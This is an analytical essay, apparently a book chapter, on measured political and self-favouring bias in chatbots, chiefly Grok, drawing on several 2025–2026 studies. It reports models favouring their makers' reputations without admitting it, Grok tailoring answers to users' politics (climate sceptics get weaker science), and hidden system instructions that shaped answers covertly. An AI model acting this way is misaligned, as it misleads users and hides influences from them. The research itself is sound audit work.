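Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper measured a tendency of this kind in 21 models, three from each of seven companies. They gave the models 206 news stories, each reflecting badly on one of those companies. Most of the stories came from the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and experts suggested some others. Finke and Casper used 25 prompt templates, including requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was fair, whether the user should boycott the company, and whether its leadership should change. Other language models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company, without being told which model had written it.

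A raw average would mislead, because some models are kinder to everyone and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each score *Y* as

*Y* = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θ_c χ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and the next four terms account for the model answering, the story, the judge and the template. The term χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ otherwise, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. They wanted to estimate θ_c, the extra favour that company *c*'s models show their maker, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.

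Suppose, for example, that Grok gives stories about xAI an average score of 3.4 and other stories 3.0, while other companies' models give them 2.8 and 3.0. The other models' scores suggest that the xAI stories are 0.2 points worse than the rest, yet Grok scores them 0.4 points higher. The gap is 0.6 points on a scale four points wide, or 0.15 of the scale's width, which is about what Finke and Casper found for xAI.

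| Company | Partiality towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

They checked these figures against a million random shuffles of the unexplained part of the scores, much as Kröger and Barkett did with Grok's answers. The results for the top four companies were far too large to be chance, while those for the other three could not be distinguished from zero. They had registered the method in advance. The estimates hardly changed when they allowed for models whose training had not included a story, and the judges showed no bias towards their own makers.

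xAI's figure is about four times OpenAI's, but individual models overlap more than the companies do. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.130, slightly below DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.133. The measure is also relative. It shows that Grok is kinder to xAI than other models are, after allowing for how kind each model is in general, but not whose assessment of a given scandal is correct.

One of the 206 stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering on Israel and Gaza. Using a template, Finke and Casper asked Grok 4.3 how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, and required a single position without hedging. Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed. It called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected, acknowledged and fixed, and credited the company for its transparency and speed. xAI had announced a change within a week, but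 users had published the searches days before xAI wrote that "we spotted" the problem, and xAI had also promised a further fix to the model. The reply is not typical. Finke and Casper printed it because, of all Grok 4.3's answers about xAI, it most exceeded the favourability their model predicted.

They offer three possible causes, which can overlap. A company might want its models to protect its reputation. It might produce the bias by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing, which tends to be favorable to the employer. Or the bias might arise in the model from information about who made it. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk somewhat supports the first cause, although Fortune reported that xAI blamed one employee for it. The searches of July 2025 look more like the third, because by xAI's account the model inferred from its identity that it should agree with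 the company. The searches don't prove that the same process explains the later scores.

Disclosure would reduce the harm whatever the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them and that their answers therefore deserved some scepticism. Finke and Casper found no other model that did this. But Claude was not reliably open about its bias. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest in their reasoning but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against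 ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

### Do models share their creators' politics?

A model can protect its maker's reputation without sharing its maker's politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, published in a journal in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues studied models' politics by asking 19 of them to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. The first prompt was a simple request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This method avoids asking a model outright for its opinion, which is the situation in which Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts.

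The researchers tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for minority groups, and averaged every model's ratings by tag. Among the American models answering in English, Grok and Google's Gemini were furthest apart, in ways that match the popular image of both companies. Gemini gave higher ratings to figures associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while Grok gave relatively higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance.

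Among American models, Buyl and colleagues found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's were ideologically similar to xAI's, and that Meta's were closer to Google's. One would not expect Anthropic's models to resemble those of Musk's company if models simply reflected their owners' politics. Models differ more clearly by country. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models did in English, and rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians less favourably.

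Even there, the creator's choices may not be the main cause. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. A government that controls much of the text in a language can affect models that foreign companies train on that text. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

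Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models. He also argued that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model always has to choose what to emphasise. His argument is a reason to doubt any single neutrality score, but testers can still check whether a model holds both sides to the same standard.

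The Grok in this study was version 1.5, from 2024. The "politically incorrect" line and Musk's request for training facts both came later, so neither can have caused the model's relative warmth towards nationalist figures.

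## How far the 2025 instructions moved Grok's political answers

In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis that directly tested the effect of xAI's instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used the API to send Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had written for Grok at different dates.

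By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

These figures show which way the answers moved but not how far. Suppose 22 answers moved right, 14 moved left and five stayed where they were. If each of the 36 moves were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a general move to the right. The sorting by subject is harder to explain by chance. Many of the individual shifts may also be real, since the reporters examined thousands of answers, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

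xAI can hardly have wanted the social answers to move left. One possible explanation is that it kept telling Grok to distrust authority. Distrust of authority tends to favour lighter regulation of business, which a survey scores as right-wing, and fewer legal limits on abortion, which it scores as left-wing. That doesn't explain the answers on discrimination, though, since people who distrust government often oppose anti-discrimination laws too. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", as eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reported.

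### Which instruction did the work

Grok's answers had been getting more conservative since May, but the first update after the antisemitic posts of 8 July moved them clearly to the left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. Days later they moved back to the right. xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of 8 July, so the leftward shift is some evidence that the line had been pushing answers to the right.

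But Grok could shift rightward without the line. On 11 July xAI gave the bot new instructions to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and The Decoder reports that the shift then accelerated. xAI did not bring back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers until 15 July. (Grok 4's separate prompt file did contain the line on 11 July, but the Times was studying the public bot on X.) If that chronology is right, the answers behind the "more than half" figure came from a prompt without the line, and the instruction to distrust the media is at least as much to blame.

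The dates also affect how far Grok seems to have moved. In one of the Times's most striking examples, Grok said on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July it was dismissing that idea as "subjective fluff" and saying there are two. If Grok gave the earlier answer while using the prompt as it stood after the deletion, the comparison starts from its most left-wing point that summer and exaggerates the change since May.

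The reporters also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", the version for businesses, which runs without xAI's public instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. "Neutral" is relative here, because eWeek notes that studies have found a left lean in both of those chatbots. Still, the difference suggests that much of the public bot's slant came from the instructions. xAI chose those instructions but evidently did not foresee all of their effects, so The Decoder goes a little too far in concluding that the slant was a deliberate editorial choice.

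### What replaying old prompts can measure

Let *y*(*a*) be a score for how right-wing an answer is. In the notation used earlier, with weights θ, system prompt *s* and question *q*, the average lean under a prompt is

L(*s*) = E[*y*(*a*)], where *a* is drawn from p_θ(*a* | *s*, *q*)

and the effect of replacing prompt *s*₁ with *s*₂ is

Δ = L(*s*₂) − L(*s*₁)

The weights and the question are the same in both terms, so any difference beyond random variation must come from the prompt. Comparing the bot's posts from May with its posts from July would not isolate the effect of the instructions, because the users, news and arguments also differed.

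Holding the model fixed also removes some of the usual objections to political questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a standard test question suggests a certain kind of asker. When the researchers made the asker explicitly conservative, the models' apparent left lean collapsed and in several cases reversed. This is a serious problem for measuring where Grok stands, but it matters less for Δ because the Times asked the same questions every time, so the effect of a constant guess about the asker would largely cancel out. It would not cancel out if a new prompt changed how much Grok tried to please the asker.

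*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried five prompting strategies on nine models and found that Grok-3-mini was the most consistent, changing its stance on only five of 24 issues, while Mistral's model changed on 19. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a prompt moved most of 41 answers, because an answer can move right without changing sides, for example by going from strongly to mildly favouring a higher minimum wage. The prompting strategies also differed from xAI's instructions, and a small Grok model may not behave like a large one.

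The replay leaves out threads and search results, either of which could have changed the bot's answers on X. In the best-known case of an answer changing after Musk complained, a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it named "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

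xAI could not have retrained the model overnight, so a new prompt is the obvious explanation. Search is another. By morning X held Musk's complaint and many replies to it, and a bot that looked up recent posts on the question would probably have found them. Replaying the two prompts with search turned off and then with search turned on would help to separate these causes.

Other answers from that summer have the same difficulty. Around the time of the July change, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Grok was voicing an opinion on one of the plainest questions of party preference, though nothing in the published instructions called for it. But it is impossible to tell from a single public reply whether the new prompt, the wording of the question or the source Grok happened to find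 was responsible.

The other large omission is retraining, since a replay deliberately keeps θ fixed and xAI has replaced the model several times since. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that answers on abortion changed considerably between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. The Times's figures describe a few prompts from mid-2025 and shouldn't be read as a measurement of Grok today.

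### Who has been more violent since 2016?

The Times's example about political violence is the most useful because evidence can largely settle the question. Researchers have counted attacks and deaths, so Grok's answers can be judged for accuracy as well as political lean.

The fullest recent count is *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It counts 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States from January 1994 to 4 July 2025. It includes only premeditated violence, or threats of it, by people outside government who sought political goals through a broad psychological effect. The data end two days before the date of the July prompt, so they are a good check on what Grok wrote, although CSIS did not publish them until September.

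The libertarian Cato Institute instead counted only people murdered in politically motivated attacks over 51 years. Four researchers classified the killers' ideologies separately and agreed 95.7 per cent of the time.

| Count | Right-wing | Left-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks since 2016 (CSIS) | 152 | 35 |
| Deaths over the same decade (CSIS) | 112 | 13 |
| Attacks and plots, January to 4 July 2025 (CSIS) | 1 | 5 |
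| Murders, 1975–2025, without the Oklahoma City bombing (Cato) | 195 | 68 |

The figure of 35 left-wing attacks excludes foiled plots. Axios' *Study* (2025) compares the 152 right-wing attacks with 41 on the left, but CSIS's figure of 41 covers all left-wing incidents, including plots. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* uses 35, which is more consistent. By either count, right-wing attackers carried out roughly four times as many attacks as left-wing attackers and killed more than eight times as many people.

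Conservatives have objected to studies of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) argues that the studies cherry-pick cases, misrepresent motives and exclude key events. Some cases are certainly doubtful. Cato admits that online critics found errors in earlier versions of its study, although correcting them changed the number of victims by less than 1 per cent. Reversing the CSIS result by reclassification alone would require moving 59 of the 152 right-wing attacks, nearly two in five, into the left-wing column, which is far more than a few cases of misread motives.

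The definition of an incident is more open to criticism. An earlier CSIS brief, *The Rising Threat of Anti-Government Domestic Terrorism*, explains that the data set excludes many cases of rioting and street violence. Daniel Byman, who led the 2025 study, told The Public's Radio that arson attacks on Tesla would not count either, because nobody seems to have been trying to kill people. The left would need 118 more incidents to overtake the right. Counting every violent protest of 2020 might well add that many, but the count would also have to include right-wing street violence, and it would measure something closer to disorder than terrorism.

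Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) criticises the CSIS count from the other direction, saying that CSIS left out several apparently right-wing plots from early 2025 without explaining why. It cites another data set that lists 154 plots and attacks of all kinds in the first half of that year. Because totals vary so much with the rules for inclusion, deaths are a safer basis for comparison, and the gap between right and left is wider by that measure.

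Grok gave at least three different answers to this question within two months.

Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok told the Times that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". This was evasive, because researchers had been publishing such statistics for years, and the reply gave users no information about what they showed.

The live bot gave a much better answer on 17 June. It wrote that right-wing attacks accounted for most deadly incidents, cited Reuters and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, and warned that definitions of violence vary (Gizmodo reproduces the exchange). Musk called this answer "objectively false". When another user asked whether Grok agreed with Musk, it replied that it did not fully agree, because its analysis relied on "academic and think tank data, not media narratives", according to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*.

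xAI had published no new instructions for the bot between those two answers, so the improvement may have come from search, from the wording of the question or from ordinary variation between runs. A replay that put May's prompt to the model would have missed the best answer Grok gave.

Under the prompt of 6 July, which contained the "politically incorrect" line, Grok told the Times that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok had written about deaths in June, but this answer was about incidents, where the choice of definition matters most. The quoted sentence included neither a definition nor a source.

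The claim was politically incorrect in the usual sense, but it did not meet xAI's own condition that such claims be "well substantiated". That requires at least that the best available counts support the claim, and they contradict it. Grok could have argued for a broader definition that included riots, but it would then have needed to name a count that used one and admit that the standard terrorism figures supported the opposite conclusion. Grok's phrase "Data and analysis suggest" made the claim sound supported by evidence, but Grok gave none.

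A candid answer in July 2025 would have said that right-wing attacks since 2016 had been more numerous and much deadlier than left-wing ones, and that counts including riots and property damage might look different. It could have added that left-wing incidents had been rising from a low level. It might also have questioned whether attackers fit the categories of left and right. Rachel Kleinfeld, who studies political violence at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Political Violence Overview 2026* that most recent attackers mix ideologies and that many are angry about issues that don't clearly belong to either side. Grok could have said all of this without voicing an opinion about either party.

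### A change of lean is not a gain in accuracy

Musk said he wanted to correct errors, so moving an answer to the right might have improved it, depending on where the answer started and what the evidence supports.

By the CSIS count, the right's share of all left- and right-wing attacks since 2016 is *e* = 152/187, or about 81 per cent. If an answer implies a share *x*, its error is |*x* − *e*|. A chatbot that put the share at 95 per cent would be exaggerating in a way that favours the left, and moving its answer to 81 per cent would make it both more right-wing and more accurate. Moving it further, to 45 per cent, would make it more right-wing still but much less accurate. A score that measures only political lean would record both moves as shifts to the right.

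Likewise, if most of a model's errors favour the left, correcting them will make it look more conservative, and that shift is no reason to criticise it. The Times's findings neither support nor refute the claim that Grok made such errors in May. To find out, a tester would have to select the questions with factual answers, establish those answers independently and grade each version of Grok against them.

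Many political questions have no factual answer. The greatest threat to Western civilization, for example, depends on what someone values in that civilization and how they weigh distant dangers against near ones. Grok's answers, "misinformation" and later "low fertility rates", were both opinions, so changing from one to the other made it neither more nor less accurate. A reticent model would have described several possible threats and the reasons people give for each.

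The gender question mixes the two kinds. If "gender" means biological sex, most biologists describe two sexes while recognising that some people's bodies don't fit neatly into either. If it means identity or social role, there is no fixed number. Grok used one meaning in its answer of 8 July, and on 11 July it used the other and presented the result as science. A better answer would have explained that people use the word differently.

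Lean is also a poor measure of reticence. Suppose a model scores −0.6 on a question about taxes because it argues for higher ones, and a new prompt makes it present both sides instead, for a score of 0. The answer has moved right only because the model stopped giving its opinion. Another model could move from 0 to 0.6 by starting to argue for tax cuts. Each would count as an answer that moved right. The neutral results from unprompted Grok suggest that the second kind of change was common in the public bot, but the published counts don't separate the two.

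### Spotting a change without judging it

The Times knew when xAI had changed the prompt because xAI had published the changes. When a company doesn't announce a change, the test that Kröger and Barkett adapted can flag it by comparing the average meaning of two batches of answers. Their detections with Grok 4 all came from a single altered prompt, sampled repeatedly, so they provide little evidence of how well the test would catch other edits.

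Their other experiments were more varied, though the prompts were short and artificial. In one, they made GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 sympathetic to conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate, and told the models to let these beliefs influence their answers without mentioning them. The test questions were about subjects such as inequality, schools and surveillance, and never touched on the theories. The method still detected 185 of 186 altered cases and raised two false alarms in 114 unaltered ones. This result is encouraging for anyone worried about instructions like xAI's, which told Grok to presume media bias and not to repeat this to the user.

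The test cannot show which way the answers have moved. It measures the similarity between earlier and later answers, which is the same in either order, so a prompt that pushed Grok to the right and a later one that exactly reversed the shift would produce the same result. The test could also flag an improvement in accuracy as easily as a new falsehood.

Averaging also makes the pattern the Times found harder to detect, because economic and social answers that move in opposite directions partly cancel when the software combines them into one vector. If 22 answers move right by one unit and 14 move left by one, the average of all 41 moves right by only about a fifth of a unit. The test might still detect the change, because the wording of the answers would probably change in other ways too, but an auditor would do better to run it separately for each subject.

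At the usual threshold of 0.05, someone who ran the test every day for a year could expect about 18 false alarms if the company changed nothing. A stricter threshold reduces that number but makes small edits easier to miss.

Kröger and Barkett suggest following up with methods that estimate which party or set of values a model's answers resemble, although they think existing tests of that kind are too expensive to run often. An auditor could run the cheaper test daily and use the full questionnaire only when that test detects a change. People would still have to check the factual answers against the evidence, since neither test does that.

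## When Grok takes a side in 2026, and with whom

The tests of 2025 compared Grok's answers under different prompts. In 2026 researchers varied other conditions, such as who was asking, whether Grok could search the web and how much room it had to answer. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the testers asked for different things. In one test, more than nine in ten of Grok's recommendations were for Republicans, while in another it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

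### Engagement, stance and accommodation

Engagement is whether a model takes a position at all, and stance is which position it takes. Accommodation changes the stance from one user to the next. Engagement can also depend on the user. For example, a model might give its opinion on abortion to conservatives but not to liberals.

An average bias score mixes these together. Suppose a tester scores answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and counts every refusal as a 5. For users of type *u*, let *e*(*u*) be the share of answers that take a position and *m*(*u*) the average position among those answers. The tester's score is then

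A(*u*) = *e*(*u*) · *m*(*u*) + (1 − *e*(*u*)) · 5

If a model takes a position with strongly conservative users 15 per cent of the time, and calls for a total ban whenever it does, its average score with them is 4.25. That looks moderate, although every position it took with those users was at the very end of the scale. Averaging over all users hides even more. A model can score 5 by never taking a side, by always recommending a compromise, or by giving answers that score 10 to liberals and 0 to conservatives.

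The political scientist Joan Timoneda designed *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* around this problem. Timoneda calls a model's policy on whom to answer, and what to tell them, its "speech regime", and describes five types:

- **Engager:** takes a position with most users, and the position moves with the user.
- **Fixed position:** takes the same position with nearly everyone.
- **Abstainer:** takes no position with anyone, or almost anyone.
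- **Selective abstainer:** takes a position with some kinds of user and not others.
- **Conditional engager:** seldom takes a position, but moves with the user when it does.

A politically reticent model should abstain on abortion. A candid model should have a fixed position on a question that evidence can answer.

### 7,500 scripted conversations

In the summer of 2026, Timoneda tested six models through scripted conversations: Grok 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemma 4, and one each from Mistral and DeepSeek. The conversations covered five topics. Abortion and Catalan independence are questions of values, climate change is a question of evidence, and the evil of Nazism is morally settled. The fifth topic, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, served as a control because little is at stake in agreeing with the user.

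In the abortion script, the user greets the chatbot, mentions an upcoming election and then reveals a view over several messages. A strongly conservative user calls abortion murder, a strongly liberal one wants it legal, "full stop", and three milder users fall between them. All five then ask, "So should abortion be legal?" and press twice for a direct answer. For comparison, other users ask the question straight away, without revealing a view.

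Timoneda ran every combination of model, topic and user 50 times, for a total of 7,500 conversations. The scripts differ only in the user's views, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from those views.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and where it fell on the scale. They agreed 93.9 per cent of the time, and Timoneda dropped the answers on which they disagreed. Both judges were also among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone. A human coder also scored a sample of 700 answers, and 78 per cent of those scores were within one point of the judges' scores.

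A "refusal" in these results is any reply in which the model gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides at length. The refusal rate therefore doesn't distinguish reticence from evasion.

### Abortion: two models that meet one side halfway

| Model | Answers that take a position | Shift towards the user per step | Average position, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.79 | 4.82 to 8.40 |
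| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 1.53 | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 0.43 | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.73 | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 0.30 | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | None | None |

A step here is the distance from one type of user to the next, for example from moderately to strongly conservative.

Grok took a side in about one answer in seven, and about equally often with liberals and conservatives. With strong conservatives its average was 0.07, almost a total ban. With strong liberals it was about 4, slightly to the restrictive side of the middle of the scale.

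Measured by the slope alone, Grok and GPT accommodated users about equally, but over opposite halves of the scale. GPT told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives split among liberal, neutral and conservative positions and averaged out to a compromise. Grok gave liberals the compromise and roughly repeated strong conservatives' own views back to them.

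Grok's slope is estimated from only 122 answers, and the conversations in which it took a side may not be typical of the rest. The result did not hold in the strictest check, in which Timoneda replaced every refusal with whichever extreme score would most weaken the pattern. It did hold in a milder check, which assumes only that changing a user's politics shifts the model's willingness to answer in the same direction across conversations.

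An exploratory analysis of the messages before the main question gives some further support. Grok was the only model that argued against the user. By the user's last statement, its replies to strong liberals averaged 3.49 because it was telling them that abortion needed restrictions.

Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strong conservatives (35 per cent) and in 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the conservatives got a liberal answer and some a conservative one, so the groups differed mainly in how often Claude took a position. The script may have contributed, because its strong conservative wants an abortion ban with "no exceptions", which invites a reply about medical emergencies. Claude's earlier replies to that user argued for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy. Whatever the reason, Claude was more reticent with some users than with others, which is not what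 Anthropic says it wants.

Gemma came closest to consistent reticence. It took no side in any of its 900 answers. It explained both sides at first, and when pressed said that the question has no objective answer. But its earlier replies to strong liberals had leaned liberal, reaching 7.03 before returning to the middle, so a user could have had a fair idea of which side Gemma favored before asking.

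On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 per cent of the time regardless of who asked, while DeepSeek, which had mostly refused on abortion, answered most users and agreed with them. For every type of user, Grok leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain, the position Spanish conservatives hold. So Grok's answers can lean to the right even when it isn't adapting them to the user's views.

### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

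Timoneda ran the abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. The Grok 3 run was not part of the registered plan, but it allows the two releases to be compared on the same questions.

Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the main question and the first request for directness. When the user pressed again, it took positions mostly with liberals, including 56 per cent of strong liberals and 68 per cent of moderate ones. It accommodated users on both sides, with answers averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. It took only two positions with strong conservatives, and both scored 0.

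Grok 4.3 was readier to take a side. It gave 34 per cent of strong liberals a position the first time they asked, and by the second request it was giving one to 62 per cent of moderate conservatives. What it told liberals had changed most. Their answers averaged 4.7 at first and fell to 3.9 under pressure, so a strong liberal who insisted on a straight answer got a slightly more conservative one. Moderate conservatives still got 3.58 and strong conservatives 0.83. (That last figure differs from the 0.07 above probably because only GPT-5.5 judged the answers in this comparison.)

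With refusals counted as 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72. A standard bias score would have shown only a small move to the right, not that Grok had stopped agreeing with one side while still agreeing with the other.

The prompts xAI wrote in 2025 can't easily explain this. Timoneda's API tests didn't include them, and in the New York Times's replays they had tended to move answers on abortion to the left. Retraining is the most likely cause, though xAI could also have changed instructions that API users don't see. The direction matches Musk's public complaints about left-leaning chatbots, but the data don't show whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the test on Grok 3, because it is no longer available.

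### Climate change, Nazism and guns

When Grok accommodates users' views, people hear different opinions on abortion, but on climate change some of them get worse information. Grok's answers on climate change averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed no views, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus that humans are causing the warming and that it is a serious threat. After a conversation with a strong sceptic, the average was 6.78. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each moved by less than 0.2 points between the two extremes.

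Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Roughly a quarter took the sceptic's side, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Grok could evidently give a better answer, since it did so for users it knew nothing about. Each request for directness moved its answers 0.85 points back towards the consensus.

Users who accepted the science also got a weaker answer than strangers did, with an average of 8.35. Accommodation alone would have raised that average. The longer conversation may have made Grok more cautious, or an approaching election may have led it to hedge.

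Gemma, by contrast, took a position with sceptics only a little over half the time, but when it did, it agreed with the science. This is closer to evasion than to accommodation, and it is less harmful in one way because it doesn't give sceptics a false verdict.

All six models condemned Nazism, including to a user who thought the Nazis had been judged too harshly. Grok scored 10 out of 10 with that user. This is reassuring about Grok 4.3 in a private conversation, but not about the bot on X.

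At the end of the abortion conversations, the user changed the subject to guns. Grok was the only model whose answers on gun control changed with the user's views on abortion, although the user had given no opinion on guns. It must have inferred a general political outlook and applied it to a new question. All six models could place users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, so the others had much the same information but didn't use it this way.

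Grok also accommodated users most on pizza, where its answers covered nearly the whole scale. All six models agreed with the user to some extent there, which shows they could follow a user's lead, so their restraint on abortion reflects how developers trained or instructed them.

### The same models in thirty words

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to several models through their APIs, without any information about the user. He limited each answer to 30 words, then marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers.

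In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the version as Grok 4.3, which Timoneda also tested. Both tests also included Claude Opus 4.8. The Post found that 43 per cent of Claude's answers gave only the left's arguments, while in Timoneda's test Claude hardly ever took a side on abortion except with strong conservatives.

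The tests covered the same models within about a month of each other, so the difference must come mainly from the tests themselves. Schaul told the models not to write in the first person, which rules out "I don't take sides on this". Thirty words also leave little room for two arguments, so an answer that would have given the other side's case in a second paragraph can end up one-sided. Anthropic made a similar point, telling the Post that Claude usually has more space for context.

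Length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fit both sides into 30 words almost every time. When they gave only one argument, the other models, including Grok, more often chose the left's. *The Decoder* suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs, which would explain why xAI has found it hard to move Grok to the right on every issue. The choice of questions also matters, because a model can be conservative on abortion and left-leaning on taxes. Schaul's questions covered subjects such as the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy and the death penalty.

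The Post's scoring also has a weakness at Gemini's end of the scale, because it rewards giving both sides of a question that someone could reasonably regard as morally settled. For example, Gemini gave arguments for and against the United States conquering territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest.

### Forced to choose in 479 elections

Election picks are easier to score than arguments because nearly every candidate with a chance is a Democrat or a Republican. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It asked about each race three times on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, using the APIs with web search on.

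The prompt named the race but not the candidates and gave no information about the voter. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". The counts below come from Convovo's published data, which 林 (2026) analysed for a Taiwanese news site in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
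|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Independent or other | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) are based only on the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Among those answers, Grok chose the Republican 92 per cent of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time. Among all answers, the figures are 66 and 75 per cent, because both models refused more than a fifth of the time even though they were told to give a name.

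Neither model seems to have tailored its picks to the likely voter. Someone who asks about a heavily Republican district is probably a Republican, yet GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 such districts. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. This is compatible with Timoneda's finding that Grok accommodated people who had described their views, because Convovo's prompt didn't describe the user's views.

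### What happened without search

Convovo repeated the test with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties listed. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, or 92 per cent. GPT did so in 43. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in a pilot of 30 races without search, Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. GPT refused in five and chose 24 Democrats and one Republican.

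Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was largely determined by its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. The sources each model used are consistent with this. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent, and posts on X in 41 per cent, alongside non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

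But Grok also chose what to search for. Leaving out the system prompt and thread from the earlier notation, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is

p(*a* | *q*) = Σ p_θ(*a* | *r*, *q*) · p_θ(*r* | *q*)

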